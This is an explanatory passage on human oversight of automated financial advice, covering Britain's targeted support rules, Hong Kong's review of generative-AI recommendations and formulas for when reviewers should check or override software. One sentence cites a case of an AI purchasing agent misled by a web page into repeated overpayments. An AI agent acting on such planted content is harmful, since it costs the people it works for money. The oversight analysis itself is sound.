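EU law largely lets firms decide how often an adviser should review the software's recommendations. Regulators in Britain and Hong Kong are more specific about investments. Since April 2026, Britain's FCA has let firms recommend investments to groups of similar customers without assessing each customer. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) expects a person to check an investment recommendation written by generative AI before the client receives it.

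### Recommendations for groups

Only 9% of British adults received regulated advice about investments or pensions in the year to May 2024, according to the FCA's *Supporting consumers’ pensions and investment decisions* (2025). Many people cannot afford full advice, and firms hesitate to give specific help for free because it might legally count as advice. In response, the FCA introduced a cheaper service called targeted support, which it estimates firms could offer to at least 18 million people within a decade. The FCA made the final rules on 26 February 2026, and they took effect on 6 April. Firms need the FCA's permission to offer the service.

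Under the FCA's rulebook chapter *COBS 9B Targeted support* (2026), a firm first identifies a situation in which customers need the same kind of help, such as having a lot of money in cash. It then defines one or more segments, which are groups of people in that situation who usually also share certain characteristics. For each segment, the firm prepares a single "ready-made suggestion". It may give a customer the suggestion only after confirming that she has all the characteristics the segment requires and none that would exclude her.

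Helen, an invented customer, is 46 and has £40,000 in a savings account. Her bank has defined a segment for people with more than £20,000 in cash and no investments. The segment excludes anyone who has expensive debts or expects to spend the money within five years. The bank suggests that people in this segment keep six months' spending in cash and invest the rest in a low-cost fund of shares and bonds. Its software already has Helen's balance on record, collects details of her debts and plans, and shows her the suggestion. Since she spends £2,000 a month, she would keep £12,000 and could invest £28,000.

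The bank does not carry out the usual suitability assessment for Helen. When it designs the suggestion, the bank must have reasonable grounds to believe that the suggestion suits an individual in her segment. It should also be able to show that it considered the fund's costs, its target market and the financial strength of the company that provides it. If 100,000 customers fit the segment, they all rely on the same design review for protection, so a mistake in it could harm all of them.

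The segment has to be detailed enough for the bank to judge whether the suggestion is suitable, but not as detailed as an advice firm's comprehensive look at someone's circumstances. A cautious bank therefore cannot keep adding questions to cover every unusual case. The FCA wants to prevent customers from thinking they have received individual advice. If a firm cannot find a suitable suggestion without a comprehensive look, the customer probably needs a different service, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA sets out good and poor practice for firms*.

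A firm may ask fewer questions by making assumptions about a segment if it has evidence for them. However, the FCA does not allow assumptions that are material to whether the suggestion is suitable. If the fund would be wrong for people who cannot afford a loss, Helen's bank has to find out whether she can afford one, even if most people with her savings could.

### Products covered and customers sent elsewhere

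The rules cover most mainstream investments, including funds, pensions and life policies with an investment element. They also cover structured deposits, which are savings accounts whose return depends on something like a share index. They exclude insurance that provides only protection, such as Denise's ten-year policy. A British firm that wanted to recommend that policy through targeted support would have to follow the ordinary rules for advice.

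Firms also may not use targeted support to recommend certain high-risk investments or to suggest that a customer combine several pensions. The FCA set the pension restriction because it considers that the right choice depends on the features of each pension and on the customer's circumstances. Of the 68 organisations that commented on this restriction, 27 disagreed, and many of them argued that customers need more help with this decision.

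A firm must direct customers elsewhere only when it suggests an annuity, which is usually impossible to reverse. It may recommend features, such as payments that rise with inflation, but it may not name a product or quote a price. It must send the customer to the comparison tool run by MoneyHelper, a free public guidance service, and then end the targeted support session. It may later refer the customer to a broker who covers enough of the market.

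For everyone else, the FCA uses the weaker word "should". If Helen had expensive debts, the bank could not give her its suggestion. It should consider preparing a different suggestion for people with debts or, where appropriate, directing her to other help, such as MoneyHelper. The FCA did not make this compulsory because it will not always be possible, but it expects a firm that does neither to have a clear reason. No rule requires the bank to arrange for her to speak to a person.

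### What a customer volunteers

Suppose Helen intends to leave her job next year and live partly on her savings while she trains as a nurse. The bank's question about spending the money within five years should exclude her. But she may answer no because she thinks the question is about a large purchase, like a car.

If Helen mentions her plans to an employee or types them into a chat, the bank cannot ignore them. A firm must not give a customer a suggestion if it knows, or reasonably ought to know, of information indicating that the suggestion may be unsuitable. The bank can ask Helen more questions, see whether she fits another segment or end the session. The rule also covers relevant information the bank already has, if the staff or software providing the service can readily access it. The FCA says, for example, that details from a mortgage application made several years earlier may not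 be readily accessible.

Under this duty, an employee can listen to Helen and withhold the suggestion, but he can't adjust it to her circumstances without giving individual advice. If he overrides the suggestion in targeted support, he can therefore usually only give her another segment's suggestion or none.

The duty to consider information that customers volunteer may also encourage banks to offer the service without an employee. Twelve organisations told the FCA that considering this information would be very difficult, and fourteen warned that firms might offer the service only online. Helen could not mention her training on a form that accepts only yes or no. The FCA kept the duty because dropping it would conflict with firms' other obligations, but it does not require firms to offer a channel in which customers can speak freely. Older people and others who struggle with digital services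 could lose out because they are less likely to use an online service and more likely to need to explain something.

According to International Adviser's *Finance firms could face FOS complaints for unsuitable targeted support*, if a firm ignores what it knows, the customer may have grounds to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. But Helen will find it harder to show that the bank did anything wrong if she never mentioned her plans and answered a clearly worded question incorrectly.

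### The Consumer Duty

Targeted support relies heavily on the Consumer Duty, an FCA rule that took effect in July 2023 and requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The Duty covers product design, price, the information customers receive and the help available afterwards. It does not require firms to offer targeted support or to have a person review each recommendation.

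A firm that offers targeted support must monitor how customers fare. It should check whether its segments, suggestions or matching process are causing harm, and whether some kinds of customer routinely fail to fit any segment. It does not have to reassess each customer later or track each person's results.

Helen's bank could meet this expectation by checking what customers do after following the suggestion. If many of them withdraw their money within a year, the question about spending plans probably isn't working. The bank could then ring a sample of those customers to find out what they had misunderstood, and rewrite the question to mention leaving a job. This would help later customers in Helen's position, though Helen might already have sold her investments at a loss.

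The consumer group Which? (2025) supported stronger protection than the FCA proposed. It objected that the draft rules did not explain what counts as a reasonable basis for judging a suggestion suitable. It also pointed out that firms can approach customers who never asked for help, and that these customers may therefore not realise the suggestion isn't individual advice. The FCA has since published the examples that A&O Shearman describes, but the final rules still leave much to firms' judgement.

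### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, who was about to leave the regulator, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, describes five roles that a person can have alongside AI:

- An operator uses the AI as a tool.
- A collaborator plans and acts together with it.
- A consultant's client, in effect, receives options and a recommendation from the AI and makes the decision. (Mills calls this role "consultant".)
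- An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared.
- An observer monitors the results while the AI acts within agreed limits.

Under Hong Kong's circular, a firm's employee approves the AI's recommendations. In targeted support, Helen makes the decision, and the bank's staff are closer to observers once they have finished the design.

Mills concludes that the regulatory framework, including the Consumer Duty and the regime that makes senior managers personally accountable, remains sound. Firms wanted to know how to apply these rules to AI and did not ask to replace them. But Mills expects accountability to become harder to trace as AI does more, and thinks firms will need a clearer account of what human oversight involves. He recommends that the FCA monitor the move to more autonomous systems and adapt its rules. The FCA's leadership will decide whether to act on this recommendation.

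The review also suggests that the alternative to targeted support is often a chatbot. About 26% of consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, although few realise that the formal routes to compensation do not apply. The FCA reports that 20% of the more than 5,000 people surveyed for the same research in April 2026 said they would be likely to use AI that acted autonomously within goals they had set. If a rule requiring human review made regulated help slower or more expensive, some of these people might turn to a service with no review.

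### Britain's new law on automated decisions

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 of the GDPR. Since February 2026, British firms have generally been able to let software make important decisions by itself if they have an ordinary legal basis for using the data. They must also tell customers about the decision and let them put their case, contest the result and have a person intervene.

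A British bank that refuses a loan automatically therefore no longer has to argue that automation was necessary for the contract. Stricter conditions still apply to health data, as in the EU, so an insurer like Denise's would need either her explicit consent or a reason of substantial public interest before pricing her policy automatically.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in making it. To judge this, a firm must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling (using personal data to predict or evaluate something about a person). The government can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

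The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, explained the idea in guidance on AI issued before the Act. Reviewers must take an active part and have the authority and competence to go against the software. They should weigh its recommendation against all the available data and any other relevant factors. An employee who routinely passes on the software's answer does not meet this standard. The Commissioner's office promised to update its guidance after the Act passed.

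Helen can ignore the bank's suggestion, just as Denise can ignore the website's recommendation, so this law probably does not apply. Helen's protection therefore comes almost entirely from the FCA's rules.

### Hong Kong's check before the client sees the recommendation

The SFC issued its circular on 12 November 2024 with immediate effect, according to Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024). It applies to investment firms that use generative AI language models in their regulated business, whether they build the models or buy them. MinterEllison's *SFC Stresses the Importance of Human Oversight in Using AI* reports that the SFC had seen firms use these models to answer clients' questions, summarise information, write research reports, identify investment signals and produce computer code.

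Firms may adjust their controls to the risk of each use. IQ-EQ's *Use of generative AI language models by financial institutions* notes that the SFC considers investment recommendations, advice and research high-risk. For these uses, the SFC expects firms to validate and monitor the model, and to test whether rewording a request changes its answers. Firms should tell clients that they are dealing with AI and that its answers may be wrong. A person should also review the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client.

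According to Freshfields' *Hong Kong financial regulators issue rules on the use of AI*, senior managers must stay closely involved for as long as the firm uses the system and must employ qualified people to oversee its development or purchase. The reviewer is therefore one of several controls.

The review is meant to catch hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model produces as if they were true. A model might give the wrong fee for a fund or describe a fund that has closed. A reviewer can catch both mistakes by checking the fund's documents. She needs the documents and enough time to read them, but she doesn't need to predict markets better than the model.

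A recommendation can be factually accurate but unsuitable, as when every statement about a fund is true but the fund is far too risky for the client. The SFC's code of conduct separately requires a firm to make sure its recommendations are reasonably suitable for the client, based on what it knows or should find out about her. A firm that asked its reviewer to check only the facts could follow this part of the circular and still break the code. It would make sense to give the reviewer the client's file as well.

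The circular also applies only to language models. An automated adviser that chooses funds with a fixed formula falls under guidelines on online platforms, which took effect in 2019 and call for firms to test and supervise their algorithms. A client may therefore receive the formula's choice without anyone checking it first, whereas a person would probably have to check a language model's recommendation of the same fund. The difference makes some sense, because a fixed formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, so tests are a good guide to what it will do, but a language model may state a fee correctly to one client and incorrectly to the next.

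### Helen's suggestion under both regimes

Suppose Helen could receive the same suggestion from a bank in Britain or an investment firm in Hong Kong. The British bank gives everyone in her segment the same prepared text, while the Hong Kong firm has a language model write a recommendation for her. The table shows how each regime would probably deal with five possible faults.

| Fault | Britain | Hong Kong |
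|---|---|---|
| The text gives the fund's yearly fee as 0.2%, but it is 1.2% | The bank should find the mistake once, before any customer sees the text | The reviewer should find it if she looks up the fee |
| The fund is too risky for people in Helen's position | The bank should find this when it designs the segment | The accuracy check would miss it, but the firm must also assess suitability |
| Helen says she is leaving her job, and the software carries on | The bank must consider what she said | The firm must consider it when assessing suitability, and a reviewer who sees the conversation could stop the recommendation |
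| Helen does not mention her plans and misunderstands the question | The bank will probably miss it | The firm will probably miss it unless its suitability questions are better |
| A chatbot invents a tax rule while explaining the fund | The bank may find out later from monitoring | The reviewer may find it before Helen sees it |

The last fault could arise in Britain if the bank let a chatbot discuss the prepared suggestion with customers. If the chatbot invented a rule in one conversation out of 500, the bank could easily miss it when testing a few hundred. The bank could reduce the risk by having the chatbot answer questions about fees and tax in approved wording, and pass any that the wording doesn't cover to an employee.

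Eight organisations told the FCA that AI's ability to tailor its answers to each person was in tension with a service based on segments. The more a chatbot adapts the suggestion to Helen, the less the bank can rely on having tested it in advance. At some point the bank would be giving her individual advice, which targeted support does not cover.

### What each approach costs

A firm bears most of the cost of targeted support before the first customer uses it. It has to research its customers, design and test the segments, build the matching software and obtain permission. It must also hold at least £500,000 in capital. Respondents to the FCA's consultation warned that this would favour large firms, which might steer customers towards their own products. The rules allow a firm to recommend its own products, but it must disclose if it considered no others. They also ban most commissions from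 third parties, so commission gives Helen's bank less reason to choose one fund over another.

In Hong Kong, the cost of checking rises with the number of AI recommendations. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 18 million people the FCA hopes to reach, the work would take 1.5 million hours. That would occupy roughly 830 people for a year, or 83 for a decade, which the industry could easily afford. Individual advice would cost far more, since at five hours per person it would occupy about 5,000 advisers for the decade. Britain's approach therefore saves money mainly by avoiding individual assessments, and a brief accuracy check would add little to the cost.

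But that check would also add little protection for a prepared suggestion. The reviewer would read the same text thousands of times and, once someone had corrected it, would find nothing new. She would do more good by checking whether the software had matched a sample of customers correctly. When a language model writes the recommendations, each one may contain a new mistake, so reading them all is more worthwhile. But the client has to wait for that review, and a firm that wants its chatbot to answer instantly may limit it to general information.

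### Evidence for the two approaches

The case for Hong Kong's review is plausible but indirect. In the experiments with bankers and students, reviewers who saw only the software's data did not clearly improve its predictions. Those reviewers had to predict uncertain outcomes, such as whether a borrower would repay. A reviewer checking a fund's fee can look up the correct answer, so she should do better. Her success will depend on how often she opens the document, especially after hundreds of accurate recommendations in a row.

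The evidence on targeted support is more direct, but it mostly concerns what customers do and understand. TISA's *Designing Targeted Support Report* (2026), from a British savings and investment industry group, describes an online randomised trial with nearly 5,000 adults. People who received tailored recommendations invested more than those who received none. Recommendations based on attitudes, such as willingness to take risk, increased the amount invested by up to 30% compared with those based on demographics alone.

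Industry sponsors supported the research. The amount invested is also a poor measure of success for someone like Helen, who would be better off keeping her money in cash. The trial still suggests that the choice of segments matters a great deal. If questions about attitudes can change the amount people invest by that much, a bank that earns fees on investments has an incentive to choose the questions that raise the total most. The FCA would need to check who invested more and whether they could afford to.

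The FCA also ran experiments on how to explain the service. *Reading between the lines* tested whether more information about a suggestion and its origins helped people understand it when they were deciding how much to pay into a pension or how to take money out. A companion FCA paper tested the same thing for a suggestion to invest spare cash. Baxter reports in *FCA unveils targeted support plans* that participants had a mixed understanding of how targeted support differs from individual advice. Their understanding matters because the service depends on customers noticing when a suggestion doesn't fit. If Helen believes the bank has considered her whole situation, she has little reason to mention that she is about to give up her salary.

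The FCA plans to review targeted support within two years of March 2026, when it began accepting applications. It will look at how many firms offer the service, how many customers use it and what firms suggest to them. It may also examine whether customers are better off, but not until after those two years.

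## When an intermediary should review or override

Hong Kong's regulator expects a person to check every investment recommendation that a language model writes. EIOPA leaves European insurers to write their own rules on when an agent must look at a case. An insurer can start by comparing how other firms and regulators have arranged review:

| Case | What triggers review | Does the reviewer judge before seeing the output? | What the reviewer can know that the software does not | Can the reviewer change the result? |
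|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard's Personal Advisor | The client books a call | No | Anything the client mentions, such as savings elsewhere | Indirectly, if the client changes an answer |
| German consumer loans | A yellow signal | No | Circumstances that don't fit the form | The analyst can, but front-desk staff usually can't |
| Robinhood's options accounts | Unclear, as FINRA found only limited oversight | Unclear | Why an applicant's answers conflict, if anyone asks | A qualified supervisor should be able to |
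| German savings bank experiment | Every case | Yes | Nothing | Yes |
| Chinese small-business loans | Every application | Probably not | What the applicant says in a half-hour meeting | Yes |
| Targeted support in Britain | The customer says something that casts doubt on the suggestion | No | What she said | Only by withholding it or using another segment's |
| AI recommendations in Hong Kong | Every recommendation | No | The fund's documents and perhaps the client's file | Yes, before the client sees it |
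| EU right to human intervention | The customer asks | No | Her explanation | Yes |

Only Yang and colleagues had reviewers judge each case before seeing the software's output, and those bankers had no information that the software lacked. Most of the other reviewers can gather new information, but they see the software's answer before judging the case. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites a study of 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of experience. The Supervisor suggests that reviewers record their own judgement first if the task is not urgent.

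Denise's agent could do this and also learn new facts by asking what she wants the insurance for. He would then note the policy he would recommend before opening the website's recommendation. If the two differed, he would have a reason to find out why. This would add a few minutes to the call, which is reasonable for life insurance.

### When review pays

Review helps when the reviewer corrects a wrong output and does harm when she changes a right one. It costs money in both cases. On average, it is worthwhile if

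*p*·*d*·*H* − (1 − *p*)·*f*·*G* − *c* > 0

where

- *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong
- *d* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects
- *H* is the harm she avoids by correcting one
- *f* is the share of right outputs that she wrongly changes
- *G* is the harm that such a change does
- *c* is the cost of one review.

Suppose 5% of a life insurer's recommendations are wrong. Its agents correct 40% of these, and each correction saves the customer €4,000 on average. The agents also change 5% of the right recommendations, which costs each of those customers €500. Each review costs €30 in agent time. The corrections are worth 0.05 × 0.4 × €4,000, or €80 per case, and the needless changes cost 0.95 × 0.05 × €500, or €23.75. Subtracting the €30 for the agent's time leaves a net gain of €26.25 per case.

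This result reverses if automation bias halves the share of errors the agents correct, and review then loses €13.75 per case. Agents have to correct about 27% of errors for review to break even. If they corrected fewer than about 12%, review would leave customers worse off even if the agents worked for free.

Whether review is worthwhile also depends on how often the software is wrong. When agents correct 40% of errors, review breaks even if about 3.4% of outputs are wrong. An insurer that improves its software may therefore eventually need to stop reviewing every case.

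Estimates of harm should include customers' losses. If the insurer counted only its own expected costs from complaints and compensation, say €1,000 for each wrong recommendation, the corrections would save it €20 per case. It would have no financial reason to spend €30 on a review, even though its customers would gain more than €30.

The formula treats each error separately, but software often repeats its mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that buys supplies for a manufacturer. A misleading web page leads it to pay 20% too much, and it places forty such orders before the monthly review. In the paper's model, the expected harm from each unreviewed action rises as people review fewer actions. Reviewing many actions can therefore be worthwhile even when the expected harm from a single one is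 less than the cost of reviewing it.

The model assumes that reviewers catch every error and introduce none, and Darapaneni and colleagues chose its numbers for illustration. But the point about repetition is sound. An insurer has good reason to review heavily after it launches or changes its software, and to review less once it knows how often the software is wrong.

### Which cases to review

An insurer can review only selected cases. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the other figures are unchanged. Reviewing all 1,000 would lose €22.50 per case. But if a trigger picks out 100 cases that contain 12 of the 20 errors, reviewing only those 100 would gain €140 per case.

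Good triggers can help reviewers find many more errors. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested a method for finding job applicants whom biased software had harmed. Reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked as most biased found 55% of the harmed applicants, while reviewing a random 5% found 6%. An insurer may not do as well, because many of its errors come from facts that aren't in any file.

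A firm with few reviewers should give them the cases with the largest expected saving and stop referring cases when that saving reaches zero, even if the reviewers have time left. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) derives this rule and tests it on an environmental task. In that test, referral was worthwhile only if reviewers were right at least about 93% of the time, so even a well-chosen referral can be worthless if the reviewer is not accurate enough.

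High stakes are a good trigger for review because correcting an error prevents more harm. If a wrong recommendation cost €40,000 instead of €4,000, review would break even when about one output in 300 was wrong. German banks involve more people in loans above about €1 million, according to *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), the Berlin institute study that described the traffic-light system. Irreversible decisions, such as buying an annuity, also deserve review beforehand, because a later check can't undo the harm.

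Contradictory answers suggest that an output is wrong. The EDPS gives the example of a benefit claimant whose declared income conflicts with official records, and recommends that the software alert a person. The EDPS also warns that software often can't detect when a case is beyond its capabilities. A firm should therefore not rely only on the software's confidence score to trigger reviews.

Sometimes the software lacks a fact that would change the result. A bank adviser told Züger and colleagues about a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months and the payment would easily last until then, but the bank's system treated him as having no income. Another interviewee complained that online applications have no box where customers can explain their circumstances. If a firm added one, the software could send any application with a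 written explanation to a human reviewer. Reviewers would probably also correct more errors in these cases, because they could see the missing fact.

Signs that a customer is vulnerable can justify a review even when the software is no more likely to be wrong than usual. A man whose wife has just died may have little money to cover the cost of a mistake, and he may accept the first policy he sees. He is also less likely to complain later, so the firm has less chance of finding the mistake without a review.

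A customer's objection is a strong reason to review a case because she often provides information the reviewer needs. It should lead to a real review even if the software reports high confidence.

### When to override

Once an agent has reviewed a case, he has already spent the time, so the cost of review no longer matters. He only has to compare the two possible mistakes. Let *q* be the chance that this particular output is wrong, given everything he now knows. If he overrides it, he can expect to avoid harm of *q*·*H* and cause harm of (1 − *q*)·*G*. Overriding therefore pays when

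*q* > *G* / (*G* + *H*)

With the earlier figures, this is 500 / 4,500, or about 11%. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) uses a ratio of the same form to decide when software should classify a case as positive.

The threshold is low because a missed error costs eight times as much as a needless change. When the chance of error is 11%, an agent who overrides would change a correct recommendation in eight cases out of nine. If both mistakes cost the same, he should override only when the output is more likely wrong than right.

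The formula also assumes that the agent's replacement is right whenever the software is wrong. An agent may correctly reject a policy as unsuitable and then choose another unsuitable one. If the agent's replacement is right only half the time when the software is wrong, and is otherwise no better than the original, the threshold rises to 20%.

An intermediary who is in doubt should usually ask a question before deciding. At the 11% threshold, the customer's expected loss is about €444 whether or not the intermediary overrides. A €10 phone call that settles the matter avoids nearly all of that loss.

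An agent can't calculate these chances exactly, but he can ask himself why he thinks the output is wrong. A good answer includes a fact that the software lacked or misread and the reason it changes the result. Habit usually doesn't provide such a fact. One adviser told Züger and colleagues that staff in the credit department turn customers down because the bank once had a default in the same industry. One default says little about the next customer, and the software may already take the industry into account. Experience is more useful for deciding where to look. A credit risk expert in the same study said that someone with ten years in the job quickly knows which part of an application to examine.

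If an override earns the agent commission, that is a reason to suspect it, because the agent gains whether or not the customer benefits. An agent's dislike of a result is weak evidence that it is wrong. An agent may hate telling a friendly customer that her insurance will be expensive, even if the price is right.

Reviewers may not recognise when their reasons for overriding advice are weak. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a sentencing study in which race, age, marital status and employment all helped predict when judges departed from the algorithm's advice.

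### Denise's policy, price and prompt

Denise was unsure whether to report her heart scan and asked for a call, so her application should go to a person. On the call, the agent asks whether anyone depends on her and learns about her daughter, information the software lacked. Given this information, the chance that the ten-year policy is wrong for her is far above 11%.

He still has to find the right replacement. A lifelong policy costs more, and if Denise couldn't keep up the payments, her daughter might again receive nothing. He should ask what she can afford and what other support her daughter will have. The best replacement may be a ten-year policy for the mortgage and a smaller lifelong one for her daughter.

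Once the agent knows about Denise's migraine, he should ask an underwriter to correct the price. If the mistake adds €5 a month for ten years, it will cost her €600, which justifies €30 of the underwriter's time. The underwriter may want a doctor's letter before changing the price, because she could also have a heart condition.

The agent also needs a reason to follow the prompt to sell critical illness cover. His commission is a weak reason to accept or override an output. He should find out whether the customer's sick pay and savings would cover her mortgage payments during a long illness. If they would, he should probably ignore the prompt. Otherwise, the cover may be worth offering, provided she can afford it as well as the life insurance.

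### How to measure reviewers

To use the rule, a firm needs to know how many errors its reviewers correct and how many right outputs they spoil. An override rate alone doesn't provide either figure. The three invented reviewers below all work on the recommendations in the earlier example, of which 5% are wrong, and all have the same override rate:

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs changed | Override rate | Average gain or loss per case |
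|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 2.4% | 6.75% | +€139 |
| Ben | 40% | 5% | 6.75% | +€26 |
| Carl | 6.75% | 6.75% | 6.75% | −€49 |

Carl's overrides are no better than random, but a manager who sees only the override rate can't tell him from Anna. The same problem affects the audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. According to the EDPS, police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether they were right to.

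Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes recording four outcomes of review. The reviewer may correct an error, accept an error, needlessly change a correct output, or pass an unclear case to someone else. The first two counts give the share of errors corrected. Dividing the third by the total number of correct outputs gives the share of correct outputs needlessly changed. The proposal is theoretical, and Lonkar did not test it on reviewers. A firm that uses it needs to know which outputs were wrong.

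One way to measure how often agents correct errors is to plant some, as *Check the box!* suggests. Airports do this with X-ray screening, according to the EDPS. Software adds images of fictional weapons to the scans at unpredictable times and immediately tells the screeners whether they caught them. An insurer could put invented applications in its agents' normal queue and stop them before they become policies. About 55 planted errors would give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, just enough to distinguish agents who correct 40% of errors from those at the 27% break-even point. Needless changes to correct outputs are rarer, so the insurer would need about 460 correct outputs to estimate a rate of 5% to within 2 percentage points.

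The planted errors should be as hard to notice as real ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts rejected 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. An insurer that planted only obvious mistakes would overestimate how well its agents catch real ones.

The insurer should also measure what the customer finally receives, because an agent who says in a survey that he doubts a recommendation may still pass it on. The experts in *EduPanel* rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, so they could often distinguish them. Yet after seeing the AI's ratings, they revised their own almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%).

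The insurer needs mystery shoppers to test whether an agent asks good questions, because an invented application comes with no customer to question. A tester could apply for the ten-year policy and mention a dependent daughter only if the agent asks about family.

Independent second reviews measure performance on real customers. A second reviewer judges a random sample of cases without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's decision, and someone with better evidence settles any disagreement. The sample has to include outputs that the first reviewer accepted, because the missed errors are among them. Two people who read the same incomplete form may miss the same fact, so the second reviewer should ring at least some of the customers.

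Second reviews also help the insurer estimate how often the software is wrong. As Lonkar points out, finding no errors in a sample doesn't prove there are none. But if about 90 random cases contain no errors, the insurer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below the 3.4% needed to justify reviewing every case. This holds only if the second reviewers would have recognised every error.

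Where there are enough cases, the firm should compare individual reviewers. *Man and machine* describes research in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. If the same is true of underwriters, an insurer could gain more by sending difficult cases to its best ones than by adding another round of review.

### Time, authority, pay and records

More thorough reviews should catch more errors, but they take longer. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed AI-written reports, some of which contained one wrong figure. It caught 32% of the errors when it could look up one figure, 48% with three lookups and all of them with nine. The paper counted each lookup as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours. On those assumptions, making all nine lookups saves time compared with no review if more than 4.5% of reports contain an error, while a single lookup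 saves time if more than about 1.6% do.

The experiment used only 25 faulty reports for each number of lookups, and human reviewers may behave differently. But it suggests that a short check in the right place can be worthwhile when a full review isn't. For life insurance, that check might be one question about who depends on the customer.

Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they find. Denise's agent should be able to pause her application until an underwriter replies, even if he can't set prices. To reduce the fear of blame that the EDPS describes, a firm could promise not to penalise an agent for an override that turns out badly if he checked the relevant facts and recorded a sensible reason.

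Performance targets can undermine human review. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared tax records with what welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). A target for overrides would be no better, because staff could meet it most easily by changing correct outputs. Insurers could instead reward agents for how well they catch errors planted to test them, and have a colleague approve any override that increases the agent's own commission.

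Lonkar recommends recording what the reviewer did, how long it took, the reason and any later correction. For advice, the record should also contain the software's original output, the agent's first judgement and any new facts he learned. In Denise's case, the agent might write that her adult daughter will depend on her for life and that the form doesn't ask about dependants.

If dozens of agents record that the form is missing the same question, the insurer should add it. Fewer recommendations would then be wrong, and the insurer would have to reassess which cases still justify a review.
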